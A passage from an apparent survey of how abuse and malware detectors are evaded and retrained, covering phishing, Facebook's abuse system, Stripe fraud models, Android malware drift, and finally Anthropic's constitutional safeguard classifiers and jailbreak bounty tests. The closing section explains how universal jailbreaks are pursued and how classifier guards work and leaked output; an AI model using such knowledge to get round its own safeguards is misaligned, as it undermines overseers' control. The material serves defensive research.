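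Berlin's question makes sense for a company with limited staff, but the answer depends on how well the common attacks work. If defenders learn to catch pages with blurred or missing logos, phishers will have more reason to try something else. The lack of optimised attacks today may partly reflect how easy evasion still is. If so, it is weak evidence of what phishers would do against a better detector.

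Berlin also argues that the optimisation is less difficult than building a tool that can produce many different attacks with no recognisable marks in common. This explains why an individual phisher wouldn't bother, but it is less reassuring about phishers as a group. The identical blocklists in 126 kits show how readily they copy one another's work. If one skilled developer put an optimisation tool into a kit, its buyers could use it without understanding the model.

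The best argument for planning ahead is that weak tests can make a poor defence look good. PhishIntention, the detector that DynaPhish builds on, rounded off values inside its networks, which makes gradients hard to compute. Almost no attack succeeded in its original tests. Roh and colleagues replaced the rounding with a smooth approximation while calculating their attacks, which then succeeded against the individual networks 84.1% to 95.6% of the time. A company that had relied on the original tests would have learned of the weakness only when somebody exploited it.

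A defender who tests against strong attackers may not need to retrain. Saha Roy and Nilizadeh tested their detector against 15 ways of altering a page's code without changing its appearance. Changing the parser alone eliminated the failures for ten of them. For example, some attacks added harmless links that the browser never displays, and the parser now ignores such hidden material.

Three other alterations, which disguised scripts, buttons or input fields, also required retraining on altered pages. They caused 13.6% to 20.9% of predictions to fail before the fixes, and 1.1% to 1.5% afterwards. These results cover only alterations that the researchers had prepared for.

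The model still detected only 85.9% of pages that used scripts to evade detection, because the training data contained only 715 examples. The researchers collected another 17,305 phishing pages in July 2024 and found 411 that used such scripts. After they retrained the model on these pages and altered copies of them, the detection rate rose to 97.2%.

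## Facebook's abuse system: large attacks and response time

A phisher can use stolen Facebook accounts to bring people to a convincing fake login page. He sends a link from one person's account to that person's friends, who are inclined to trust it, and every friend who types in a password gives him another account to send from. The damage therefore depends heavily on how quickly Facebook stops the campaign.

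*Facebook Immune System* (Stein, Chen and Mangla, 2011) describes the software Facebook built to stop such campaigns. The software checked every action on the site, from viewing a page to sending a message. By March 2011 it was making 25 billion checks a day, with peaks of 650,000 a second. Stein, Chen and Mangla all worked at Facebook, so the paper's claims about performance come from the system's operator.

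### The adversarial cycle

Stein and colleagues divide the contest between attacker and defender into four phases, which they call the adversarial cycle.

| Phase | What happens | What ends it | Who is in control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | The campaign runs unnoticed | Facebook detects it | Attacker |
| Detect | The campaign continues while Facebook prepares a countermeasure | The countermeasure goes live | Attacker |
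| Defense | The campaign no longer works, but the attacker hasn't noticed | The attacker notices | Defender |
| Mutate | The attacker looks for a way around the countermeasure | A new version of the campaign starts | Defender |

The "Detect" phase begins only once Facebook has detected the campaign, so its name is a little misleading. The phase's length is the response latency, which includes any time needed to train a model and load it onto the servers.

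The defender tries to shorten the Attack and Detect phases, when the campaign does its harm, and to lengthen the Defense and Mutate phases, when it does little harm. Facebook shortened Attack by collecting user reports and searching for unusual patterns, and Detect by making new models quick to build and load. It lengthened Defense by hiding its responses, and Mutate by relying on features that are hard for attackers to change. Facebook aimed to make attacks unprofitable.

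In an early example of this cycle, phishers sent messages with predictable subject lines from stolen accounts, and Facebook easily filtered them. The phishers then broke up the text with punctuation, formatting codes and images, and spread the messages over more of the site's channels. Facebook responded by using spam reports, signs of the disguise and the senders' network addresses. To get around the address checks, attackers needed botnets, which are networks of infected computers, or proxies, which relay traffic through other machines. These measures ended the campaign, but Stein and colleagues add that similar attacks "happen all the time".

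### Why speed came before accuracy

Stein and colleagues also plot the hourly number of messages in a phishing campaign. The phishers started with a few accounts, and within a couple of hours they had captured more and the volume was growing exponentially. The system detected the campaign in hour 8 and immediately applied a countermeasure. It then improved the countermeasure to return accounts to their owners, and the volume fell as the phishers ran out of accounts. Stealing an account again takes a phisher longer than rewording a blocked message, which takes seconds.

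When an attack grows this fast, waiting for a better classifier can do more harm than good. Stein and colleagues imagine an attack that has reached 1,000 users today and will reach 100,000 by tomorrow. They would rather respond today with a classifier whose false positive rate is 2% than wait a day to bring the rate down to 1%. They add that time spent perfecting one model delays the response to other attacks, and that the training examples become less relevant as the attackers change their methods.

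The comparison leaves out how many legitimate messages the classifier checks. Suppose that deploying the 2% version a day early spares 99,000 users. If it checks a million legitimate messages that day, it wrongly blocks 20,000 of them, which seems acceptable, but if it checks 100 million, it wrongly blocks 2 million. About a fifth of the site's 25 billion daily actions were "writes", such as messages and posts, so a 2% error rate on all of them would have meant about 100 million wrongly blocked actions a day.

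A rough classifier is therefore practical only on a small part of the traffic. Facebook could limit it to that part with policies, rules that decide where a classifier applies and what happens next. In one example, a message goes to the spam folder only if it contains a link, the fake-account classifier's score is above 0.41 and the bad-link classifier's score is above 0.74. Analysts could change these conditions without retraining either classifier. According to Stein and colleagues, a well-chosen condition can greatly reduce false alarms while letting only slightly more abuse through.

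Payment companies can tolerate fewer false positives. *How we built it*, a Stripe engineer's account from about 2023 of the company's fraud detector, Radar, says about one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent and claims that Radar wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate payments. In a million payments, that means about 1,000 frauds and 1,000 lost sales. At a false positive rate of 2%, Stripe's customers would lose about 20,000 sales to stop at most 1,000 frauds.

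### Loading changes without a restart

Facebook's engineers originally wrote each feature into the code of the classifier servers. New attacks regularly required new features, which the engineers had to code, have reviewed, test and install on thousands of machines. To avoid this, the engineers created FXL, a small programming language for building new features out of existing ones. For example, one line of FXL finds the highest spam score among all the websites linked in a message. The servers checked each new definition for errors and loaded it while they were running. They loaded models and policies the same way.

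Many of the models could also train continuously. Programs that read the site's activity logs looked for new patterns and sent fresh examples to these models, sometimes every second or faster. This is retraining too, but far more frequent than Cylance's, which happened about every six months.

A model with fixed parameters can also respond to a new attack if its features count recent events. Suppose a model adds one point for every 100 posts of a link in the past hour and blocks the link at five points. A new phishing link starts at zero and is blocked after 500 posts in an hour, without retraining. A popular news story would reach five points too, so the model needs other features to distinguish it from phishing. Facebook's simplest counters updated within 10 to 15 milliseconds. More complex features of links and network addresses took 5 to 10 seconds to update, and features that required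 a whole day's data, such as the number of different people who had posted a link, took up to a day.

Engineers could send a new model a copy of some live traffic to test whether it would slow the site down. To measure a classifier's accuracy, they could exempt a small group of users, called a holdout, from its effects. For instance, if the classifier labeled a friend request as unwanted, they could check whether recipients in the holdout rejected it. If they blocked the request for everyone, they would have no response to check or to use as a label in the next round of training.

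A change to Facebook's interface could make retraining necessary even if attackers changed nothing, because it could alter what a feature meant and break the models that used it. Stein and colleagues therefore wanted the system to monitor the models' quality and retrain them when necessary.

### Countermeasures outside the model

*Protecting the Graph* (Stein, 2011), a set of slides, summarizes how easily phishers can change parts of an attack: "Domains & URLs are cheap. Text is cheaper!" Changing the network address is harder, because the attacker needs other people's machines. Facebook could add an address check to a policy without retraining anything, but adding the address to a trained model as a new feature would require fitting a weight for it.

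Making attacks harder deterred attackers only temporarily. Phishers moved to botnets and proxies. Malware on a victim's computer sends messages from the victim's usual IP address, so the address doesn't help detect the attack. Facebook found user reports most effective against malware. Attackers also tried to manipulate these reports, so Facebook limited how many each person could make and considered the reporter's reputation.

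Bursztein, who saw spammers try to mislead Gmail's filter with false reports, recommends further precautions for models that retrain on feedback. The operator can run the new and old models on the same traffic and compare their outputs. It can also refuse to launch any model that misclassifies examples from a fixed set of known attacks and ordinary content. These checks take time, so an operator that retrains every few seconds would have to automate them.

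Defenders can hide a response without changing the model. Facebook, for example, could show a suspected phisher his own messages while hiding them from everyone else. He would see nothing wrong and might keep sending them. A careful phisher could detect this by messaging a second account of his own, or by noticing that no new passwords were arriving. Stein and colleagues mention "subverting attack canaries", the tests attackers use to check whether a campaign still works, but don't explain how Facebook did this.

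Facebook could also correct a verdict after delivering a message. Stein describes Linkshim, which routes clicks on links through Facebook's own servers. If the system accepts a phishing link in the morning and identifies it in the afternoon, it can still warn anyone who clicks on it after that. The toy spam filter, by contrast, classifies each message only once.

Puzzles meant to stop automated programs worked less well against Koobface, malware that was active on Facebook from 2008 to 2011. Koobface passed the puzzles to the owners of infected computers, with a warning that the machine would shut down unless they solved them. Many people complied, so Koobface solved the puzzles about as often as humans do.

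### Four layers of defence

By 2022 Facebook described its defences against abuse as a funnel. Apruzzese and colleagues, whose co-author David Freeman worked at Meta, Facebook's parent company, explain its four layers:

1. The automation layer checks whether a script or bot is carrying out the action.
2. The access layer checks whether the user obtained the account, or the permission to post, legitimately.
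3. The activity layer looks for behaviour that differs from that of ordinary users, such as acting too fast or contacting people in an unusual pattern.
4. The application layer checks whether the content itself is forbidden, as nudity and hate speech are.

An attacker has to get past all four layers. Research on evasion usually targets a single content classifier, which at Facebook belongs to the last layer, the application layer.

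Each layer may contain several models as well as hand-written rules, and one layer can pass its results to another. If an account looks suspicious at the access layer but not bad enough to block, the activity layer may allow it fewer actions. A separate component then chooses the response, which might be to ban the user, remove the post, present a puzzle or wait. The same post can therefore get different responses at different times.

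A blocked attacker usually doesn't learn which layer stopped him. Suppose a spammer posts an image from a newly created account, and Facebook blocks it because the account is new. If he alters the image, posts it again and is blocked again, he may conclude that the alteration was useless, even if it would have fooled the image classifier.

This makes attacks built on repeated queries much harder. The automation layer stops rapid series of queries, and the answers the attacker does get are unreliable. Suppose an attack needs 20 correct answers in a row, and each answer has a 10% chance of being misleading, because another layer blocked the post or the post only seemed to pass. All 20 will be correct 12% of the time. If the attacker repeats each query three times and uses the majority answer, the chance rises to 57%, but the attack then takes 60 queries. This assumes that the errors are independent,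 whereas an account under suspicion may get the same misleading answer every time.

Attackers who make informed guesses or prepare their inputs on a substitute model lose much less. A patient attacker can also spread queries over many purchased accounts. The funnel is an insider's description of a design, so it doesn't show how often such attackers fail.

Meta's figures on scam advertising don't establish this either. Meta (2026) reported in March that it had removed more than 159 million scam ads in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them. That percentage excludes the scam ads Meta missed. Reuters' *Meta is earning a fortune on a deluge of fraudulent ads* (2025) cites internal documents in which Meta estimated that it showed users 15 billion scam ads a day. That figure counts each time an ad was shown, so it can't be combined with the number of ads removed to calculate a detection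 rate. It suggests that a great deal of scam advertising reached users, but it doesn't show how much of that advertising had evaded a classifier.

### A scam detector with a public model

Meta has given up much of this secrecy in WhatsApp, where encryption prevents it from reading messages. In August, Meta (2026) announced an optional feature called Scam Alert and began testing it with a limited group of users. The feature downloads a small model to the user's phone to check messages from people outside their contacts. If a message looks like a scam, the recipient sees a warning that the sender can't see. Meta trained the model on user-reported scam conversations and can update it without requiring an app upgrade.

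Hiding the warning from the sender achieves less here, because Meta publishes the model's weights. A scammer can test as many drafts as he likes on his own machine, without risking an account or being stopped by an automation layer. Meta also enters every version in a public ledger before any phone receives it, so he can learn of an update before it reaches his victims. Publication lets outside researchers verify that the model looks only for scams and that Meta can't send a special version to one person, but it also tends to shorten the Defense phase, which Facebook had tried to lengthen.

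Meta will also have less evidence of evasion than Facebook does. It receives only approximate totals of the warnings shown and of what users did next. A fall in warnings could mean that scams are rarer or that scammers have learned to evade the model. Users who mark a flagged chat as trusted can choose to share the last five messages they received, which should help Meta reduce false positives. Meta learns of a scam the model misses only if somebody reports it.

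### How often operators retrain, and what they gain

In Finextra's *Stripe boosts fraud prevention with Radar 2.0*, Stripe said the new version would train and evaluate models every night. It also said that in early testing, the upgraded models had reduced fraud by over 25% compared with the old ones, without raising the false positive rate. But the upgrade also included hundreds of new signals and changes to the algorithms, so the figure doesn't isolate the benefit of retraining. Stripe made a weaker claim on a product page archived in March 2021, saying only that its infrastructure "lets us retrain models" every day.

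By about 2023, Stripe had cut Radar's training time by more than 85%, to under two hours, by removing one of its two models. Deleting that model alone would have reduced the share of fraud Radar caught by 1.5%, so the engineers redesigned the remaining neural network to compensate. They valued the shorter training time mainly because it let them run several experiments in a working day. It also made larger training sets practical, and using ten times as much transaction data still brought significant improvements. The team continued to study past attacks by hand and met every week to discuss new kinds of fraud and think of features that might help detect them.

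The largest recent gains that operators report come from new kinds of model. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Stripe's Payments Foundation Model*, a 2025 podcast interview, a large new model of payment data raised Stripe's detection of card testing from 59% to 97%. Card testing means trying stolen card numbers to find those that still work. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* describes a test in which the latest large language models detected accounts impersonating celebrities better than both Meta's existing automation and its human reviewers. Neither comparison measures how much the old model would have improved if retrained on newer data.

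Stripe's *Fraud prevention and risk management vendor RFP template* (2026) advises companies choosing a fraud detector to ask how often a supplier retrains and deploys its models. It gives no benchmark for this, although it suggests the 32% average of Stripe's own detector, Radar, as a benchmark for fraud reduction.

Frequent retraining helps only if new labels arrive as often. A Stripe engineer's talk, published by InfoQ, describes an example model that goes into service at the end of December after validation on October payments. This gap probably exists because cardholders can take weeks to notice and dispute a fraudulent payment. Retraining such a model every night would mostly add labels for older payments. Facebook's users, by contrast, can report a message within minutes.

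The payments company Cash App treats the interval as a trade-off between two costs. Cash App's *When to Retrain a Machine Learning Model* summarises a method from 2025, which can be written as

$$C = \alpha n + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_{r(t),\,t}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of times the company retrains over $T$ periods, $\alpha$ is the cost of retraining once, and $\ell_{r(t),t}$ is the expected loss in period $t$ from a model last trained in period $r(t)$. Suppose a new model causes one unit of loss in its first week, two in its second, and so on, and retraining costs eight units. Loss and retraining cost together then average nine units a week if the company retrains every week, 4.5 if it retrains every four weeks, and about 7.2 if it retrains every twelve. Four weeks is the best interval, but it falls to three if attackers make the loss grow by two units a week instead of one.

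Cash App's method forecasts future losses from the performance of earlier models and allows for uncertainty. Under this method, a team retrains when a cautious estimate of the total cost is lower with retraining than without. The forecast is based on how earlier models declined, so the method suits gradual change better than a phishing campaign that can multiply within hours.

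## Android malware detectors: retraining on a schedule

Cash App's method for choosing a retraining interval suits models that decline gradually, as Android malware detectors do. These detectors get worse even if no attacker studies them, because harmless and malicious apps both change over the years. Their operators therefore have to retrain them anyway. This routine retraining may or may not also stop apps altered to evade the detector.

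### Why detectors go out of date

Many Android detectors classify an app without running it. Drebin, a 2014 design that later studies often build on, records which permissions an app requests, which system functions it calls and which network addresses it contains. New versions of Android add, change and remove system functions, and developers rewrite their apps to match. Malware authors disguise old malware families and release new ones.

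Kamol, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *McNdroid*, measured the effect on 858,859 apps from 2013 to 2025, leaving out 2015 because they had too few apps from that year. They trained several detectors on apps from 2013 and never updated them. One typical detector with Drebin-style features had an F1 score of 91.6 on apps from 2014, 40.3 on apps from 2016 and 2017, and 35.7 on apps from 2018 to 2025. Adding features of the apps' behaviour and internal structure raised the score for 2018 to 2025 to 47.9.

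The detector's ability to rank malware above harmless apps declined less than its F1 score. The area under the curve fell from 98.4% in 2014 to 84.0% in the latest period. Some of the F1 loss may therefore come from a threshold that no longer suits the scores. A defender could move the threshold without retraining, but would still need some newly labelled apps to choose the new one.

A fixed list of features is harder to repair. Kamol and colleagues drew up their list from the 2013 training apps, so it has no feature for a system function introduced in 2018. Fitting new weights can't make up for the missing feature, just as it couldn't help the PDF detectors that didn't record the path where a malicious script was hidden.

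Harmless apps changed more than malware did, especially in the structure of their code. Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues (2025) say in *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* that updates to harmless apps typically have little effect on a detector's performance. Both can be true, because a change in an app's features causes an error only if it moves the app across the detector's decision boundary.

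None of these figures separates ordinary concept drift from adversarial drift. A malware author may rewrite an app to add a function, to evade antivirus software, or both, and the data show only that the app changed.

### Tests that mix old and new apps

Researchers can miss this decay if they randomly split apps from all years into training and test data. Suppose a new malware family appears in June and produces 100 apps. An 80/20 random split puts about 80 of them in the training data, so the detector learns from many examples of the family before being tested on the rest. In deployment, it would have had no examples of the family when the first of those apps appeared. Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025), in *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, note that mixing past and future samples in this way inflates scores. A fair test trains only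 on apps older than the test apps.

Android malware detectors can get worse quickly when tested on apps newer than their training data. In *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection*, Chen, Ding and Wagner (2023) trained a detector on one year of apps, and its F1 score fell from 0.99 to 0.76 within six months.

### A month of continuous learning

Retraining needs labeled apps, and analysts can label only a few. *DRMD* (2025) cites estimates that developers submit up to 10,000 apps a day to Google Play and that an average company can review about 80 samples a day by hand. Both estimates are several years old, but the gap is so wide that newer figures are unlikely to change the conclusion.

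Continuous learning spends this limited effort on the apps that should teach the detector most. Chen and colleagues start with a detector trained on a year of labelled apps, and then repeat the same steps every month:

1. The detector classifies all the month's new apps.
2. It gives each app an uncertainty score.
3. Analysts label the apps with the highest scores, up to a fixed budget such as 200 a month. They record whether each app is malicious and, if so, which family it belongs to.
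4. Engineers add these apps to the training data and continue training the existing model. The updated detector then classifies the next month's apps.

The simplest uncertainty score is highest when the detector gives malware and harmless software equal probability. Chen and colleagues wanted a score that would also pick out new malware families, which a detector can confidently mistake for harmless apps. They train a network to place each app at a point in space, with apps from one malware family close together, all malware in the same general area, and harmless apps well away from it. The score for a new app $x$ then compares the detector's verdict with the labels of the nearest training apps:

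$$U(x) = \underset{\text{same label}}{\text{mean}} \max(0,\, d - m) \;+\; \underset{\text{other label}}{\text{mean}} \max(0,\, 2m - d) \;-\; \lambda \log p.$$

Here $d$ is the distance from $x$ to a neighbour, $m$ is a fixed margin, $p$ is the probability the detector assigns to its verdict, and $\lambda$ is a weight. The first average is over neighbours whose label matches the verdict, and the second is over those whose label differs.

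Suppose $m$ is 1 and the detector calls a new app harmless. If all its neighbours are harmless and lie within 0.5 of it, both averages are zero. If some are malicious and lie 0.6 away, the second average is 1.4, so the app moves up the analysts' list even if $p$ is high. Apps from a new family often land between the harmless and malicious groups, where the neighbours' labels conflict.

### What the labels achieve

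Chen and colleagues tested the new method on apps from 2012 to 2018, about 90% of them harmless. A detector that was never updated missed 38% of malware on average. A detector updated with 200 labeled apps a month, chosen by the best earlier method, missed 14% and wrongly blocked 0.86% of harmless apps. With the new method, the detector missed 9% and wrongly blocked 0.48%. Updating the detector reduced missed malware much more than improving the choice of apps did.

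A second test, on apps from 2019 to 2021, went less well.

| Labels a month | Malware missed, 2012–2018 apps | Malware missed, 2019–2021 apps |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 15.2% | 27.7% |
| 100 | 13.7% | 27.4% |
| 200 | 9.4% | 27.7% |
| 400 | 7.8% | 21.5% |

On the newer apps, raising the budget from 50 labels to 200 reduced false positives slightly but brought no other improvement. Even the good results may be hard to reproduce in deployment. The data for 2013 to 2018 contained about 4,000 apps a month, so 200 labels covered about 5% of them. A company that reviewed 80 apps a day would cover less than 1% of 10,000 daily submissions. The researchers also simulated the analysts with VirusTotal verdicts collected later, which gave the detector information that real analysts would not have had at the time.

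In newer tests, monthly updates slowed the decline but did not stop it. Kamol and colleagues ran the method with 400 labels a month on their larger collection. Its F1 score was 95.9 on apps from 2014, 87.0 on those from 2016 and 2017, and 70.5 on those from 2018 to 2025. The last score is about twice that of the detector that was never updated, but about 25 points below the 2014 score.

Herzog and colleagues updated ten detectors every month on apps from 2021 to 2024, with budgets from 50 to 400 labels. Every detector's F1 score declined over the 30 test months at every budget, even though the number of new apps fell from about 5,600 a month to 1,700, so 400 labels covered a growing share of them.

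The choice of data affects this result. Herzog and colleagues found no monthly decline when they ran some of the detectors on the two collections that Chen and colleagues had used. They regard their own main collection as more realistic because all its apps come from a single market and carry their publication dates from that market. A schedule that looks adequate on one collection may be inadequate on another, so operators would have to measure the decline on their own apps.

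### Whether older detectors are easier to evade

Routine retraining would help against evasion if attacks worked better on outdated models. *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* (2026) tests this with apps from 2008 to 2020 and seven kinds of classifier, including random forests and several neural networks. One set of detectors used the permissions and other properties that an app declares. Another used counts of system calls, which are the requests a running app makes to the operating system. The researchers recorded these features on emulators and real phones.

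They used a simple substitute model to compute two attacks, then tested the altered feature vectors on the seven classifiers. SPSA, which estimates the gradient from random trial changes, almost never worked. Rounding to valid feature values removed most of its changes, so its failure is not evidence that the detectors are robust. FGSM takes a single step along the gradient, and its changes were still usable after rounding.

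Against FGSM, models lost more accuracy as the gap between the training year and the test year grew. The rank correlation between the gap and the loss ranged from 0.56 to 0.76. Some of this loss is ordinary decay, since accuracy on unaltered apps fell too, but in several cases accuracy under attack fell faster.

The effect of retraining was less consistent. The table shows the percentage of apps that the detectors still classified correctly after the FGSM attack.

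| Training data | Declared properties, emulator | Declared properties, phone | System calls, emulator | System calls, phone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One earlier year | 49.8 | 59.6 | 72.8 | 77.3 |
| All earlier years | 56.3 | 61.5 | 57.2 | 66.6 |
| Same, with fewer apps | 53.9 | 64.2 | 49.1 | 62.6 |
| Latest three years | 50.8 | 53.0 | 60.4 | 67.5 |

Retraining on data from all earlier years helped the detectors that used declared properties and harmed those that counted system calls. The retrained system-call detectors' errors mostly occurred without the attack, which reversed only about 3% of their correct verdicts. The study's general conclusion that cumulative retraining reduces the loss of robustness therefore holds only for the detectors that used declared properties.

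Even there, a second measure worsened after full retraining. Among the detectors using declared properties, FGSM reversed 25.6% of correct verdicts on the emulator, up from 22.2%, and 23.6% on phones, up from 18.2%. The two measures are also hard to reconcile. The detectors trained on one year were right about 80.7% of unaltered apps on the emulator, so an attack that reversed 22.2% of their correct verdicts should have left at least 58% correct, not 49.8%. The mismatch may arise because the figures are medians or cover different apps. The experiment also changed only feature vectors, without building any apps, so it is modest evidence that old models are easier to evade and weaker evidence that routine retraining solves the problem.

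### Old malware that gets through again

Retraining can also make a detector miss malware that its previous version caught. Ghiani and colleagues studied detectors that learn from each new batch of apps with little or no access to the old ones, because the full collection has become too large to retrain on. After an update, the new version missed as much as 3% to 6% of the malware that the old version had detected.

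As with updated image classifiers, average performance can improve at the same time and hide the losses. An attacker who kept the apps that now get through can use them again. Signatures would still stop exact copies but might miss slightly altered ones.

Ghiani and colleagues added a penalty to the training of Android malware detectors. It reduced the number of newly missed malicious apps by up to half, while overall detection stayed competitive in most cases. Angioni and colleagues had tried a similar penalty on image classifiers, with little benefit. The apps in the malware study were not altered to fool a model. For altered apps, the closest evidence is from McFadden and colleagues, who found that monthly updates made hardened detectors much easier to evade again.

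### Keeping evasive apps away from the analysts

Continuous learning can stop an evasion only if the evasive app reaches an analyst. The commercial phishing detector had the same problem, because pages it confidently passed were never labelled. Herzog and colleagues found that Android detectors also make many confident errors. One method they tested, CADE, selects apps for review that lie far from the centre of every known class, assuming that unfamiliar apps are the most likely to be misclassified. In their tests, however, its errors were concentrated among apps it scored as familiar. The detector with the highest F1 score was never the one whose confidence best separated correct verdicts from incorrect ones.

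An attacker can exploit this. In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, Yang, Lie and Papernot attacked a malware classifier together with the drift detector that chooses samples for analysts. Their attack succeeded only if the classifier classified the malware as harmless and the drift detector left it out of the month's 500 most unusual samples. The attacker had a tenth of the original training data and used it to build substitute models, then looked for a single alteration that would work on any malicious file.

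Larger alterations normally make a classifier easier to fool. But against CADE they could reduce the attacker's overall success, because the altered file no longer resembled anything in the training data and went to the analysts. Large alterations worked well against Transcendent, a drift detector that in this experiment relied on a sample's distance from the boundary between the classes. They pushed the malware so far onto the harmless side that it seemed typical of harmless software. An attacker therefore has to know or guess which kind of drift detector the defender uses.

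Yang and colleagues also tried poisoning, in which the attacker adds his alteration to harmless software. The defender correctly labels this software as harmless and trains on it, so the next model associates the alteration with harmless software. Adding more poisoned samples sometimes made the attack on CADE less successful. CADE's network separated the many similar samples by moving some of them away from the centre of the harmless class, which made them look unusual again.

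These attacks changed feature vectors, and the results on evading CADE and Transcendent come mainly from Windows files. Still, they show that a drift detector gives some protection of its own and that an attacker can plan for it. A defender could set aside part of the labelling budget for randomly chosen apps, since an attacker can't alter an app to avoid random selection. But if 40 of the month's 4,000 apps are malware that the classifier confidently labels benign, analysts who check 20 random apps have only about an 18% chance of finding even one.

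### Retraining on altered apps

A defender who has examples of an evasion can retrain on them directly. In *Do You Think You Can Hold Me?*, Berger, Dvir and colleagues (2022) tested this by altering real apps and using three detectors: Drebin, a neural network with Drebin's features, and MaMaDroid, which models how the parts of an app call one another. Some of their attacks hid text or suspicious function calls in the code. Others changed how the app declared its permission requests, or moved code to different parts of the app. The researchers retrained each detector repeatedly on altered versions of 40 malicious apps and tested it on 100 others.

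MaMaDroid improved the most. Before retraining, it detected none of the apps whose code had been moved according to a statistical rule, and afterwards it detected 96%. Retraining on apps whose code had been moved at random worked equally well against this attack. Drebin's detection of apps with altered permission requests rose from 42% to 88% when it trained on such apps, but only to 51% when it trained on apps with encrypted text.

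Training the neural network on encrypted text or hidden function calls lowered its detection of the permission attacks by 5 to 7 percentage points. Berger and colleagues suggest that retraining on one attack biases a classifier towards that attack. This is plausible, but the losses are small for a test of 100 apps, and the original network's detection rate for one of these attacks varied between experiments, from 58% to 61%.

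Training on altered feature vectors worked much less well than training on altered apps. MaMaDroid still detected none of the apps with moved code, and the neural network's detection of one permission attack fell from 61% to 50%. The simulated attacks changed features without regard for what an app needs to work. Tong and colleagues had improved such training for PDF detectors by holding the conserved features fixed, but Berger and colleagues did not try this. Moving code also shifts many of MaMaDroid's features together, in a pattern the simulated attacks didn't reproduce.

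Retraining on altered apps hardly affected how well the detectors ranked ordinary apps, although this measure can miss false positives at the threshold in use. Berger and colleagues took their malicious and harmless apps from different collections and didn't test the retrained detectors on later apps, so their results can't show how long the gains would last.

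## Safeguard classifiers around language models: updating from a few examples

Android malware detectors need hundreds of newly labelled apps a month just to slow their decline in performance. A company that runs a chatbot may have only one example of a new attack, and may want to block similar attacks before anyone makes serious use of them. The classifiers that guard language models can learn from very little data, sometimes only a written rule.

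Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, answer requests written in ordinary language. Developers train them to refuse dangerous requests, but users find ways of asking, called jailbreaks, that get an answer anyway. Some developers therefore add safeguard classifiers, which read the user's request, the model's answer or both, and block defined kinds of harmful content, such as instructions for making chemical weapons.

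Safeguard classifiers differ from spam filters in several ways. One spam message does little harm, but one detailed answer to the wrong person might do a great deal. The input is also open-ended text, and people can ask the same dangerous question in countless ways, so it has almost no features that must stay the same. A malicious PDF, by contrast, needs certain objects to work. The defender also has an advantage, because he can describe in plain words what the classifier should block and have a language model turn the description into training examples.

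Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe the safeguards that the AI company Anthropic built for its Claude models. They were most concerned about universal jailbreaks, which work on the great majority of questions in a field, because making a weapon takes many steps and a novice needs reliable help with most of them. Suppose a process has 20 steps and an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer about each. He gets all 20 answers about once in 27,000 attempts. This simplifies a model in the paper, which also allows for partial answers. Both versions treat the steps as independent, so they overstate the protection if the attacker can ask again or look up the missing steps elsewhere.

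### From a written rule to a trained classifier

Anthropic calls its list of rules a constitution. One part names what to block, such as purifying restricted chemicals, and another names what to allow, such as explaining high-school chemistry. Sharma and colleagues turn the list into a working safeguard in four steps:

1. A language model without safety training writes requests covering every category, along with harmful and harmless answers. Another model removes any refusals that slip in.
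2. Language models translate, paraphrase and otherwise vary these examples. They also write new attacks, based on descriptions of known ones.
3. Engineers add a stock of ordinary harmless text and train two classifiers, one for requests and one for answers. Both start out as general-purpose language models.
4. They set the thresholds to catch as many attacks as possible while keeping false positives below fixed limits.

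After the model writes each token (a word or part of a word), the answer classifier estimates the probability that the whole answer will be harmful, and it stops the answer once the estimate passes the threshold. Users can therefore read a harmless answer as the model writes it.

If Anthropic decided to block help with forging prescriptions, it would add that category to the forbidden list and a related but harmless one, such as explaining what a prescription contains, to the permitted list. It would then repeat the four steps. Each example gets its label from the rule it was written to illustrate, so nobody has to catch a real attack first. The phishing and Android detectors, by contrast, could learn only from examples that reached an analyst. The weakness of this method is that if the model writing the examples misunderstands a rule, the classifier will learn the misunderstanding.

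Editing the list of rules is quick, but the classifier doesn't change until somebody retrains it. A defender can avoid retraining by giving the rules to a general-purpose language model each time the model checks a conversation. Anthropic used such prompted classifiers at first. When Sharma and colleagues compared three of them with the trained classifiers, the trained ones stopped more attacks, refused fewer ordinary requests and used less computing power. The prompted classifiers probably used more computing power partly because they ran on a larger model.

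### The 2025 tests

To test an early version, Anthropic invited 405 people to a bounty programme, and about 183 actively took part. They tried to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for up to $15,000 per jailbreak. A language model graded each answer against a checklist drawn from an unguarded model's answers. An answer counted as a success if it scored at least half the unguarded model's average.

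The testers spent an estimated 4,720 hours and submitted 113 reports. No report succeeded on all ten questions, and none succeeded on more than five when Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as the unguarded model gave. One report had seemed to show a universal jailbreak because the surrounding software kept sending up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer, a fault that retraining would not have fixed.

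The version they tested refused about 44% of ordinary Claude traffic, which made it unusable in practice. Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical one for chemical weapons alone. The guarded model refused over 95% of automatically generated attacks that differed from its training examples, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. The classifiers raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations and increased computation by 23.7%. The system with this low refusal rate is therefore not the one that went through thousands of hours of human testing. When the researchers applied the improved method to the full set of weapons rules, the resulting system refused about 1.74% of ordinary traffic.

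In a later summary, Anthropic says that testers in a bounty programme found one universal jailbreak. The 2025 paper reports none, so the summary may refer to another programme.

### The 2026 version

Further testing exposed weaknesses in using separate classifiers for requests and answers. Some answers can be judged only alongside the request, so *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which evaluates the answer in the context of the conversation. The existing request classifier could do this without special training, so the improvement came from the added context.

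The exchange classifier increased computation by 50%. To reduce this, the researchers had a small classifier check every exchange and pass only suspicious ones to a larger classifier. They then replaced the small classifier with a linear probe, which takes the numbers that the guarded model computes internally for each token, multiplies them by weights and adds them up, much as the toy spam filter does with words. Because the guarded model has already computed these numbers, the probe adds almost no computation. In one example, it needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate model.

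Training the probe raises a difficulty, because each label applies to a whole exchange. A harmful answer may open with several harmless sentences, and ordinary training would push the probe to score those sentences as suspicious. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight the loss at token $t$ by

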